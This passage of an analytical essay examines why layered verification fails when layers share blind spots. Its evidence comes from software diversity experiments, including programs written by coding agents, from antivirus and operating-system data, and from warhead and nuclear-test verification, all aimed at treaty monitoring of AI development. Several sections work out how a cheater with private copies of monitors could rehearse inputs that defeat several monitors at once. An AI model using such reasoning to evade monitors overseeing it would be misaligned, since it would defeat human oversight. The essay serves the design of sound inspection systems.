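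Shared failures are more dangerous when a cheater can rehearse in private. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs, so a cheater who picked inputs at random would need about 435 tries to get past it. But version 3 also failed on 325 of the 936 inputs that made version 20 fail, so a cheater who had privately collected those 936 inputs would need only about three tries. Collecting them would take modest work, about 1,070 random inputs for each failure of version 20. Because each failed try under a treaty risks an alarm, rehearsal would turn a hopeless gamble into a plausible one.

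| Program the cheater has a copy of | Program it must get past | Tries without the copy | Tries with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 25 | Version 3 | 435 | 1 |
| Version 20 | Version 3 | 435 | 3 |
| Version 20 | Version 8 | 3,100 | 3 |
| Version 12 | Version 7 | 14,100 | 6 |
| Version 22 | Version 3 | 435 | 186 |
| Version 24 | Version 3 | 435 | no shared failure seen |

A copy of version 25 would have been even more useful to a cheater. Version 25 failed on only 97 of the million test inputs, but versions 3 and 8 each failed on 94 of those, so at least 91 inputs made all three fail. Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, so those 91 made four programs fail. If the four had failed independently, the chance of finding even one such input in a million tests would have been about 1 in 15 million. A cheater with version 25 would need about 10,000 private trials to find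 an input on which it failed, and that input would have at least a 94 per cent chance of making the other three programs fail too.

The bottom rows of the table are more encouraging for inspectors. Version 22 failed far more often than any other program, so its gaps are the easiest to find, but the other programs mostly don't share them. Only 52 of its 9,656 failures were shared with version 3. Version 24 failed 260 times, never on the same input as a Virginia program. A copy is more useful to a cheater when its mistakes are typical, so a bad copy may be less useful than a good one. Inspectors with such a table could pair layers that rarely fail together. Version 20 with version 6 lets through 3 inputs in a million, compared with 323 for version 20 with version 8, even though version 6 is much less reliable than version 8 on its own.

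The published table omits pairs of programs from the same university and records only failures that random inputs triggered. Version 24 may well share faults with version 3 that a million tests did not expose.

### Programs written by AI agents

Cost used to limit these experiments, since few researchers can pay for dozens of teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs by themselves. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five such systems and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. Of the 21 that failed, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

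On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages or companies did not prevent programs from failing together. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault again involved circles. When three points form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees, the smallest circle containing them has the longest side as its diameter. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which is larger, and wrongly concluded that the points would not fit.

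Ron and colleagues then tested every group of three programs under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 of the 17,296 triples never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The improvement is partly due to the quality of the pool, since more than half of the single programs had no failures, and anyone who could identify one of those would have done as well without voting.

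Their published totals also show what would have happened under one-out-of-N detection. The totals exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and one other pair failed together on ten other inputs. This pattern accounts for the 429 coincident failures and the 11,844 triples in which no two programs fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty of an input is the chance that a program from this population fails on it, which was about 18 in 48 for those 419 inputs. The next table averages over all possible choices of programs.

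| Programs in use | Random input defeats all of them | Input chosen for the circle mistake defeats all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 in a million | 38% |
| 2 | 57 in a million | 14% |
| 3 | 20 in a million | 5% |

Using three programs instead of one reduces the probability of failure about 20-fold against accident and 8-fold against somebody who knows about the circle mistake but not which programs are in use. The benefit is smaller against this opponent, as expected from the earlier comparison of accidental and deliberate failure for layers from one population, but an 8-fold reduction is still worth having.

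If inspectors used commercial coding agents to write several versions of their monitoring software, a state could, without stealing anything, ask the same agents for its own versions and look for inputs that defeat many of them. If it drew ten programs from the population that Ron and colleagues sampled, the chance that at least one contained the circle mistake would be more than 99 per cent. The state would have to know or guess the specification, but a treaty might make that public.

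Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) conducted a broader study of shorter programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of instruction. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, they compared pairs of imperfect solutions to the same problem. On average, 65.9 per cent of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8 per cent.

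Majority voting among three solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43 and 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from a single model, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and telling a model to be unconventional had almost no effect. The best pair of models reached 0.97, below the 0.98 of its stronger member alone. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models then available, so newer systems may make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make their remaining mistakes independent.

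They also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 solutions failed the existing tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged. Somebody who understood the flaw could probably design one grid that defeats most of them. Statistics on coincident failures can therefore understate how many shared failures a deliberate search would find.

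### Random tests and deliberate search

The circle mistake shows that failure counts on random inputs poorly predict how much work a deliberate search takes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, only about one random input in 2,400 fell in that shared gap. A person who suspects the mistake can find a failing input in minutes by drawing a flat triangle and setting the radius between those of the two circles.

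A program that passes a million random tests may still fail on as many as three inputs in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to the joint failure rate of three programs that never fail together in a million tests. Suppose the real joint failure rate is one in a billion. A million random tests would then have only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a joint failure. A state that could simulate the layers and try 100 random inputs a second would expect to find one in less than four months, and it would almost certainly use a more efficient method than random search.

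None of these experiments can detect a mistake that all the programs share with the standard used to judge them. Knight and Leveson, for example, counted a failure only when one of their 27 versions disagreed with their reference program. They considered such a shared mistake very unlikely, and rightly said that it would only strengthen their conclusion. Causing one would be a cheater's best plan. Bishop reports that in the reactor project, an incorrect acceptance test caused a shared fault in programs that everyone had thought perfect, and cross-checks later exposed it. Inspectors who grade their layers against a list of known violations face the same limit, because the list can omit violations that the layers also miss.

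Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed that when failures are very rare, experiments cannot confirm that program versions fail independently. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Assuming independence lets them calculate a joint failure rate without such a test, but the result may be far too low. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, they would calculate about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers would take this result as support for independence and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

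Experiments can therefore reveal dependence between failures when failures are frequent, but cannot rule it out when they are rare. Deterrence may require a detection rate low enough to check with a few dozen trials of a given evasion plan, but random trials are not designed to find the plan that the state would choose.

The difficult parts are easy to guess, however, and this finding from the programs is the most likely to apply to layers of verification. Students on opposite sides of a continent named the same parts as difficult. Forty years later, coding agents had trouble with the geometry in the same specification, and the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested failed together most often at the limits of the permitted input. A state looking for a gap shared by several layers would start with similar cases, such as the smallest runs, the most unusual hardware and the periods when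 equipment is being changed over. Inspectors can start there too, by separately asking the designers of each layer which cases worry them and looking for answers that match.

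## Attacks on diverse software

Operating systems, virus scanners and digital currencies have had real attackers for years, unlike the programs that students and coding agents wrote for those experiments. Some organisations run several different products side by side, hoping that one will stop an intruder who defeats another.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Bessani and colleagues counted the flaws that seven operating systems had in common. The same group's later paper, *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013), covered 11 operating systems. It used the flaws listed for them from 1994 to 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue that combines reports from more than 70 organisations. The group discarded about 290 vague, disputed or duplicated entries and read the remaining 2,270 descriptions to see which part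 of the system each flaw concerned.

Each entry lists the products its flaw affects, and Garcia and colleagues counted a flaw as common if its entry listed at least two of the systems. They assumed that one attack would work on all the affected systems. This is pessimistic, because an intruder may have to write a separate attack for each one. They repeated the count for a stripped server, which has no applications and which an intruder can reach only over the network. The table gives some of the best and worst pairs.

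| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both | Flaws in both, stripped servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and OpenSolaris | 426 | 31 | 27 | 6 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 | 495 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 | 213 | 2 | 0 |
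| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 55 pairs of operating systems have no recorded flaw in common as full installations, and 18 have none as stripped-down servers. (These figures come from counting the rows of the published table; the paper's text gives 11 and 21.) Systems descended from the same code share the most flaws. About 84 per cent of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003.

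The overlap in flaws between two programs can be asymmetric. A flaw in OpenSolaris had an 87 per cent chance of being in Solaris too, but a flaw in Solaris had only a 6 per cent chance of being in OpenSolaris. An intruder who had to defeat both would do better to search OpenSolaris first. Similarly, a cheater in the anti-missile experiment would gain more from a copy of version 25 than from a copy of version 3.

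On stripped-down servers, 180 flaws affected more than one system: 130 affected two, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more. Three of the seven let an intruder run commands with high privileges, and these affected only Solaris, the BSD systems and, in one case, Debian. Another three let an attacker jam a system through TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. One of these affected six systems across the BSD and Windows families.

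The seventh let an attacker plant false records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Garcia and colleagues attribute it to BIND, a popular DNS program, but the entry also lists two versions of Windows, and Microsoft wrote its own DNS program. Much of the weakness lay in the protocol, which gave each query too few possible identifying numbers, so teams that simply followed it inherited the weakness even if they worked independently.

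Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past records help to choose a good combination of operating systems. Intrusion-tolerant systems usually have at least four machines and survive the loss of one. One of their methods used flaws reported up to 2009 to choose OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. In the next two years, full installations of these four shared two flaws, each affecting two of them, and stripped servers shared none. Either flaw could have given an intruder two of the four machines, one more than the system can lose. An intruder facing one-out-of-N detection would need all four, and none of the flaws recorded for stripped servers in 18 years affected all four.

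### Where people looked

The database contains only flaws that somebody looked for, found and reported. It lists 44 flaws for Ubuntu in 2005, two in 2010 and none in 2011, though a full operating system is very unlikely to have gone a year without a flaw. Ubuntu is also built largely from Debian's software, yet the two have only 15 recorded flaws in common. Garcia and colleagues warn that they would miss any entry that names a component, such as the kernel, instead of the operating system that contains it, which would make their estimates of common flaws too low.

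Their selection methods nevertheless sometimes picked both Debian and Ubuntu for the same set of four, because few recent reports mentioned either. Inspectors who choose layers because they have few known weaknesses could make the same mistake by favouring a layer that nobody has examined closely.

Attention also varies over time. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, listed 118 valid flaws for Windows 2008 up to September 2010. By the end of 2011 the figure was 334. A comparison of Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 at the end of 2009 would have found 53 common flaws instead of 282.

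Garcia and colleagues list other problems that could bias the estimates in either direction. A reporter may name several systems without checking each one, or may check two and overlook a third. The database sometimes lists a flaw only for newer releases when older ones also contain it. This weakens one of their more hopeful findings, that 85 per cent of the pairs they formed from 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat had no flaw in common. They also cite Rajnovic's study of 2,356 American security alerts, 21 per cent of which affected more than one vendor. Rajnovic included applications that a server would not normally run, so the figures are not directly comparable.

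The records also do not show how often intruders used a flaw, so Garcia and colleagues base their argument for diversity partly on the work an intruder would have to do. If the machines have no flaw in common, the intruder needs a separate unpublished flaw for each. Finding them all takes longer, and somebody may repair the first before the intruder finds the last.

The second of these benefits depends on how quickly intruders find flaws. Suppose that an intruder finds a new flaw every 90 days and that owners repair each one 60 days after it is found. The intruder then never has two usable flaws at once. If AI tools cut the search to ten days and repairs still took 60, the intruder could have about six at a time. Four machines with no flaw in common would no longer be much of an obstacle, although they would still require four searches instead of one.

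### Malicious files and virus scanners

Antivirus products offer a closer parallel to inspection, because each one examines the same file and either raises an alarm or does not. Researchers at City, University of London have measured how often several products miss the same file. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic et al., 2009) used 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected between February and August 2008. The researchers sent each file every day for at least 30 days to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on each file it receives. They counted each file on each day as a separate demand.

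The 32 engines missed about 12 per cent of these demands overall. The best engine missed one of the 1,599 files on at least one day, and the tenth best missed about 16. The six worst engines missed between 23 and 98 per cent. No file got past every engine, but only one file was detected by all 32 every time.

Of the 496 possible pairs of engines, 91 missed nothing, but two-thirds of the pairs did no better than the best engine alone. Pairing two weak engines hardly helped. Of the 15 pairs drawn from the six worst engines, 14 still missed at least a tenth of demands.

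Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues reanalysed the data without those six engines in *Diversity for Security* (2011). They argued that no administrator would choose engines so poor, and that including them would make diversity look better than it is. Of the remaining 325 pairs, 80 missed nothing, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three. Any 15 engines together would have caught everything, because only 14 missed the hardest demand.

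Results from later files were less encouraging. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, collected 922 files in August 2012 with decoys in France, Germany, Morocco and the United States. They tested the files on 42 engines and again excluded the weakest, this time seven. The other 35 missed an average of 0.3 per cent of demands, and the best three missed about one in 20,000. Yet fewer than 12 per cent of the pairs and 24 per cent of the groups of three detected every file. One reason is that at least one file got past 31 of the 35 engines, so that file alone would get past 465 of the 595 possible pairs.

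An attacker who did not know which engines a target used could still choose the file that defeated the most engines. The next table gives its chance of getting past a group picked at random from the 26 engines of the first study or the 35 of the second. (The calculation is not in either paper.)

| Engines in use | Hardest file of 2008 gets past all | Hardest file of 2012 gets past all |
|---|---|---|
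| 1 | 54% | 89% |
| 2 | 28% | 78% |
| 3 | 14% | 69% |
| 5 | 3% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 24% |

In 2008, five engines would have been a strong defence even against the hardest file. In 2012, the average file had only about one chance in 330 of getting past a single engine, but five engines together would have been more likely to miss the hardest file than to catch it. A number of layers that is enough in one period may therefore be far too small a few years later.

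In other collections of files, every engine missed some of the same malware. In *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015), the best engine detected 525 of 980 varied malicious files, and all the engines together, up to 59 of them, detected 789, leaving 191 undetected. Treating a file as malicious if any engine flagged it also misclassified about 10 per cent of harmless programs, compared with around 2 per cent for the best engines alone. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that some samples of Gigabud, a family of malware for Android phones, escaped every engine.

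The City files came from malware that spreads by breaking into computers automatically, and many were probably variations on a few originals. Of the 1,599 files in the first study, 1,054 arrived only once, and Gashi and colleagues grouped these into 81 families. The engines were therefore tested on far fewer than 1,599 distinct kinds of malware.

### Engines that copy and engines that forget

*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews research on how antivirus engines influence one another. One early study observed that many engines follow the verdicts of a leading product, and suggested that companies copy or share information. Another rescanned 14,000 malicious files daily for over a year and identified five groups of engines that changed their verdicts at similar times. Copying spreads correct verdicts quickly, but a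 file that evades the leading engine will probably evade its followers too. Two inspection agencies that adjusted their detectors to match each other's verdicts would face the same problem.

An engine can also lose the ability to detect a file. In the 2008 tests, one engine missed 586 files it had previously detected. Gashi and colleagues suggest that a company may delete a detection rule because it caused false alarms. A treaty inspectorate that updates a monitor to reduce false alarms should retest it on old violations, since a state could retry a plan that failed before the update.

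The City tests examined only the part of each product that recognises known files, but complete products also monitor how programs behave. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) compared nine companies' full products with their VirusTotal versions. Surprisingly, the VirusTotal versions did better in most cases.

Algaith also studied intrusion detectors and tools that search program code for flaws. Combining different kinds of intrusion detectors caught many more attacks, with a smaller increase in false alarms. She then tested optimal adjudication, in which the defender decides in advance how to respond to each combination of alarms to minimize the total loss from misses and false alarms. The loss was lower than with one-out-of-N detection or majority voting, which only count alarms. In a treaty, however, a state that learned the rule could exploit any combination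 that the inspectors had decided to ignore. If they disregarded the power sensor whenever it raised the only alarm, the state could trip that sensor alone as often as it liked.

A 2020 survey, *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls diverse malware detectors "very effective" against zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. The City studies it cites do not support such a strong claim. They used files already in circulation, and there is no sign that anyone wrote one to evade a particular pair of engines. The tests may also have improved the engines, because VirusTotal passes files with low detection rates to the companies that make them. A careful malware writer would instead test on private copies of the engines and keep the results secret.

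### Variants that one input cannot subvert

Separate teams and companies may make the same mistakes, so another approach is to build in differences deliberately. In 2006 Benjamin Cox, David Evans and colleagues, including John Knight of the anti-missile experiment, proposed N-variant systems. A computer runs two or more variants of the same program, gives each the same input and stops if they behave differently. The variants differ so that no single input of a certain kind can take over all of them.

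One method keeps one variant in the lower half of the computer's memory and the other in the upper half. Many attacks make a program jump to, or write to, a specific memory address. Any such address exists in only one variant, so the other crashes and the monitor detects it. A second method labels each variant's machine instructions differently. An attacker who inserts instructions can give them only one label, so they fail in at least one variant.

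This protection does not depend on a secret, because an attacker can know exactly how the variants differ and still be unable to write an input that works against both. In the earlier notation, every plan of the specified kind has θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) = 0. Cox, Evans and colleagues built the idea into the Linux operating system and ran a web server on it. The main drawback was the extra computing power needed, because every variant has to do all the work.

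The guarantee covers only the kind of attack the variants are built for. Splitting the memory does not stop an attacker who changes a stored value that both variants use in the same way, or who overwrites only the part of an address that is the same in both. Nor does it help if the original program fails to check a password, because both variants will have the same flaw. An attacker would look for a kind of attack the variants do not cover.

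Energy measurements may offer a limited version of this for AI agreements. Slowing a training run to hide its power use makes it last longer, so it would be hard to evade both a peak-power sensor and a meter that adds up total energy. But the state could still claim that the energy went to permitted work, and neither instrument alone could disprove that.

### An attacker who adapted

A series of attacks on Ethereum in 2016 tested diverse software against an attacker who kept changing methods. Ethereum is a digital currency whose users' computers jointly keep a ledger and run small programs on it. Each computer uses a client, the software that checks every transaction. Separate teams had written clients from a common specification. The most popular was Geth, and its main rival was Parity, written in a different programming language.

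In September 2016 an attacker sent transactions that made the Geth client run out of memory and crash. As supporters of software diversity had hoped, the Parity client did not have the same fault, so computers running it kept the network going while Geth's developers prepared a fix.

Within days the attacker began exploiting the rules that all the clients had to follow. Ethereum's specification sets a fee for each operation in a program. The fee for one operation, which read data from disk, was much too low for the work involved. The attacker called it many thousands of times in each batch of transactions. Every client that followed the rules had to do the reading, so Parity slowed down along with Geth.

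Writing another client from the same specification would not have helped. The developers first told operators to limit the amount of work in each batch. In October all the clients adopted higher prices at an agreed time. By then the attacker had used another underpriced operation to fill the ledger with millions of empty accounts. A second rule change in November allowed clients to delete them.

Two days after the second change, Geth and Parity processed a deletion differently, with one keeping it and the other reversing it. The network split into two versions of the ledger until Geth's developers corrected a mistake in their new code. The failure was accidental, but the mistake was in code written to undo the attacker's work. Inspectors who hurriedly repair several layers after a violation could introduce new faults in the same way.

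Adaptive attackers have also repeatedly defeated stacks of machine-learning defences that had stopped attacks designed without the whole stack in mind.

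## Deliberate evasion in arms control

States that hide weapons programmes from inspectors are much rarer than malware writers, and far better funded. Arms control therefore offers few cases to count, but there is other evidence about opponents who try to get past several checks at once. Physicists have designed fake warheads to defeat their own instruments, expert committees have judged how a state might conceal a nuclear test, and a few governments have hidden whole programmes that later became known.

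### Fake warheads

Two states might agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads and let inspectors check each one first. A state that wanted to keep its weapons could hand over fakes. The inspectors can't open the objects, because the owner wants to keep the design secret.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two approaches to verifying warheads. The older "attribute" approach measures characteristics that a warhead should have, such as the total mass of plutonium and the ratio of the isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Any object with the right values passes, even a lump of metal that could never explode. The attributes themselves may also be secret. The newer "template" approach compares each object with one that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

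In one version of the template approach, inspectors pass a beam of neutrons through the object and compare the result with the template's. Each isotope absorbs neutrons most strongly at certain energies, so the result depends on the object's material as well as its thickness. To protect the design, the inspectors also put a second object in the beam, shaped to cancel out the genuine warhead and leave a nearly featureless image. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated a fake made of reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240 than weapons-grade plutonium, and found that its image clearly differed from the template's.

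A fake can also have the right material in the wrong shape. The beam responds to the total material along each line through the object, wherever it lies on that line, so two objects with the same totals give the same image. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested a box with the same composition along the beam as the genuine object, and the two gave identical signals from that direction. Viewed at an angle of 45 degrees or more from that direction, the fake failed the test immediately.

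Carelessness would almost never produce a box that fools the instrument. Someone who tested the instrument on thousands of boxes with accidental faults, such as missing parts or the wrong metal, could find none that fooled it and conclude that it hardly ever errs. A cheater who knows the direction of the beam would build one deliberately.

A small invented example shows how additional views reduce the number of fakes that pass. Each object is a three-by-three square of cells, and each cell is either filled with metal or empty, so there are 512 possible objects. The genuine one has metal in the left cell of the top row, the right cell of the middle row and the middle cell of the bottom row. Each view counts the filled cells along a set of parallel lines.

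| Views that inspectors compare | Fakes that pass, out of 511 | Chance that a random fake passes |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 26 | 5% |
| Columns and rows | 5 | 1% |
| Columns, rows and diagonals sloping down to the right | 1 | 0.2% |
| Columns, rows and diagonals sloping up to the right | 0 | 0% |

The second view makes a random fake five times less likely to pass, but a cheater who knows both views can still use one of the five fakes that pass both. A third view rules out all five if it is taken along one diagonal, but only four along the other.

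If inspectors can take only two of the four views, they can choose them at random once the object has arrived. The cheater's best fake passes three of the four, so the inspectors catch it half the time. The 2019 experiment relies on the same idea. Its designers argue that choosing the angles at random during the inspection prevents the owner from tailoring a fake to them. Each extra direction adds work, because the cancelling object has to match that view too.

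Rotation does not expose every fake. According to the 2019 paper, hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would give identical signals from every angle. Adding angles is like adding versions written by the same method, because all the angles share this gap. A different kind of measurement, such as weighing, could close it, since a thin sphere with a 10 per cent larger radius weighs about 21 per cent more. The owner might object that the weight is secret, but a balance that compared the object with the template would not have to display it.

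All these comparisons rely on a genuine template. If the owner supplies a fake template and matching fakes, every view and every kind of measurement will agree. More comparisons can't correct this common-mode failure. The inspectors need some other reason to trust the template, such as having picked it themselves from a missile on active duty.

### Concealed nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system is meant to have 321 stations, with 170 to detect vibrations in the ground, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 to detect sound in the sea and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. Governments also have their own satellites, aircraft and informants.

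The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) examines whether a state could secretly test a nuclear weapon. Its committee thought two methods deserved serious discussion, apart from keeping tests too small to detect. One muffles the explosion in a large underground cavity, and the other hides it among the blasts of a mining region.

Monitoring agencies usually quote the size of explosion that they would detect 90 per cent of the time. For seismic stations and an ordinary underground test in much of Asia, Europe and North Africa, this was about 90 tons of TNT. The committee pointed out that a cheater would care about a different figure, because a 90-ton test has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. A state that wanted a 90 per cent chance of escaping would have to limit the test to about 35 tons. By the formula for the deterrence threshold,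 a state that will accept no more than a 10 per cent risk of being caught considers the harm from being caught to be nine times the value of the test.

The committee multiplied probabilities across repeated tests. If one test has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that two both escape is 81 per cent, and the chance that three all escape is 73 per cent. This is correct if chance affects each test independently, for example through background noise at the stations. But the 90 per cent may reflect uncertainty about whether a method of concealment works at all. A method that works once will then probably work again, and the chance that all three tests escape could be close to 90 per cent. The dependence is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with three tests in place of three programs.

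It did not extend the multiplication to different kinds of monitoring. It found that xenon, a radioactive gas, might be detectable beyond the test site in at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) or more. Multiplying a 90 per cent chance of evading the seismic stations by a 50 per cent chance of containing the gas would mean little, because the two figures describe explosions of different sizes.

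The two chances also depend on each other. An ordinary underground explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock, which helps to trap the gas. A muffled explosion does not, so the National Research Council judged that it was more likely to leak. Muffling the explosion therefore weakens one signal but strengthens the other, a physical example of what designers of tailored diversity look for. As a result, 45 per cent overstates the cheater's chances.

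If a one-kiloton test promptly released a tenth of its xenon, the planned network of 39 gas stations would detect it with an average probability of 88 per cent. But that figure assumes a leak and is an average over the whole world, while a cheater picks the site and can wait for favourable winds. After seismic stations recorded North Korea's test in May 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* considered how the country could have contained the radioactive material. North Korea had tested only once before, so a state may not need long experience to defeat gas detection. It had announced the test, so it was not trying to deceive the other layers of verification.

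The committee calculated that a fully muffled test in salt could reach 2.5 kilotons with a 10 per cent risk of detection if only distant seismic stations were monitoring. The limit fell to 0.4 kilotons with stations within about 1,600 kilometres. The committee warned against treating these figures as practical possibilities, and judged that muffling and mine masking are credible only below a few kilotons worldwide and at most a few hundred tons at well-monitored places.

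*Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) put the largest test that could be concealed at one or two kilotons. Seismic detection alone seemed to leave room for seven, but the committee rejected that figure because a cheater would have to meet several requirements at the same time: suitable rock, a cavity built in secret, no leaks, and silence from everybody involved. The National Research Council later extended the list to nine groups of questions.

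Even if the obstacles aren't independent, a state with a 20 per cent chance of keeping its workers quiet has at most a 20 per cent chance of successful evasion. How far below 20 per cent its chance falls depends on how the obstacles are related. A government with money, remote land and experienced engineers probably finds several of them easier at once. The 2012 committee allowed for this by naming Russia and China as the states most capable of successful evasion.

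Lack of data also makes the cheater's task harder. The committee knew of only one nearly fully muffled nuclear explosion, an American test of 0.38 kilotons in 1966, and one partly muffled explosion, a Soviet test in 1976. Calculations before the American test predicted that muffling would weaken the signal by a factor of 125, but the measured factor was 72. Later calculations, adjusted to fit that result, predicted a factor of 50 to 65 for the Soviet test. The measured factor was 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

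Unlike a state with a copy of a classifier, a state that wanted to rehearse a muffled test would have to explode a nuclear device, which would break the treaty and might raise an alarm. But the shortage of test data also weakens the committee's estimates. The seismologists who advised it acknowledged that experts had disagreed strongly for 50 years about how large a muffled test could be.

A cheater who hides a test among mining blasts faces a different difficulty, because mining regions attract the kind of monitoring that would expose the test. Frequent blasts give monitors many past signals to compare with a new one. Mining companies also normally fire a large charge as a sequence of small ones, which produces a different signal from a single explosion. To stay hidden, a test would have to be smaller than about a tenth of the mining blast.

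All the remote layers share one gap, because tests with a yield below about a ton are essentially undetectable from a distance. Even monitors stationed nearby might struggle to tell them from permitted experiments. The committee accepted this gap because it could identify no significant advantage a state would gain from such small tests. Defining some nuclear experiments as something other than weapon tests can widen the gap. During a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 very small nuclear experiments, which President Eisenhower had declared not to be weapon tests.

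In practice, analysts combine signals, using seismic data to locate an event and radioactive gas to establish that it was nuclear. They do not treat a signal from any one station as evidence of a violation, because predecessors of the treaty's data centre recorded about 50 seismic events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes, and the radioactivity stations produce a few top-ranked detections each year from sources such as reactors that make medical isotopes. The system therefore falls short of one-out-of-N detection, in which a response from any one station is enough, because a response that looks ordinary raises no alarm.

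On-site inspections also depend on the remote layers. The National Research Council found that an inspection would very probably uncover evidence of a test above 0.1 kilotons if inspectors knew the location fairly precisely and nobody hindered them. If the remote layers miss the test, inspectors will not know where to go. Inspections of this kind can only confirm what the remote layers detect, so counting them as another layer overstates how many layers a cheater must defeat.

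### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows most of its members peaceful nuclear work but forbids them to make weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked that Iraq's declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq built a nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared work. The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimates that the programme cost 10 to 15 billion dollars and employed about 20,000 people, and says the IAEA did not know of it.

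The routine inspections missed the programme because they covered only declared sites. Even if they had detected every theft from a declared store, they would have had no chance of detecting a plant that Iraq had not declared. In the earlier notation, mᵢ(x) was 1 for every such check, and doubling the number of visits would have left it at 1. An article in the IAEA's bulletin later blamed "the whole community" for failing to see that verification must look for undeclared activities.

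Some of the secret work took place at sites that inspectors visited. Iraq's main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, contained reactors that the inspectors checked and other buildings that they did not. In *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a training dialogue from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, one speaker concludes that inspectors need assurance about undeclared work at declared sites as well as elsewhere.

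Other sources did not fill this gap, even though journalists and foreign intelligence agencies did not depend on Iraq's declarations. The press had speculated for years, but according to the IAEA's account of its 1991 inspections, no hard information was available. National governments held the little that existed. No whistleblower gave the inspectors a usable warning before the war, despite a staff of thousands. Speaking out in Saddam Hussein's Iraq was extremely dangerous.

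Intelligence analysts assumed that a modern bomb programme would choose an efficient technology and enrich uranium in centrifuges. Iraq did work on centrifuges, but its larger effort used giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. The routine inspectors assumed that Iraq's declarations were complete. Iraq's plan exploited both assumptions, so the analysts and the inspectors missed the electromagnetic effort for different reasons.

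Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed its nuclear programme. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors powers far beyond those of ordinary safeguards. A speaker in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* calls these "dream conditions for verification". Governments passed on some of their intelligence, and the inspectors set out to find the suspected centrifuges. A defector told American officials about the electromagnets, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away.

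The discovery does not show how well the inspections would have worked in peacetime, because Iraq had lost a war and the inspectors could go almost anywhere. No government is likely to accept such terms voluntarily.

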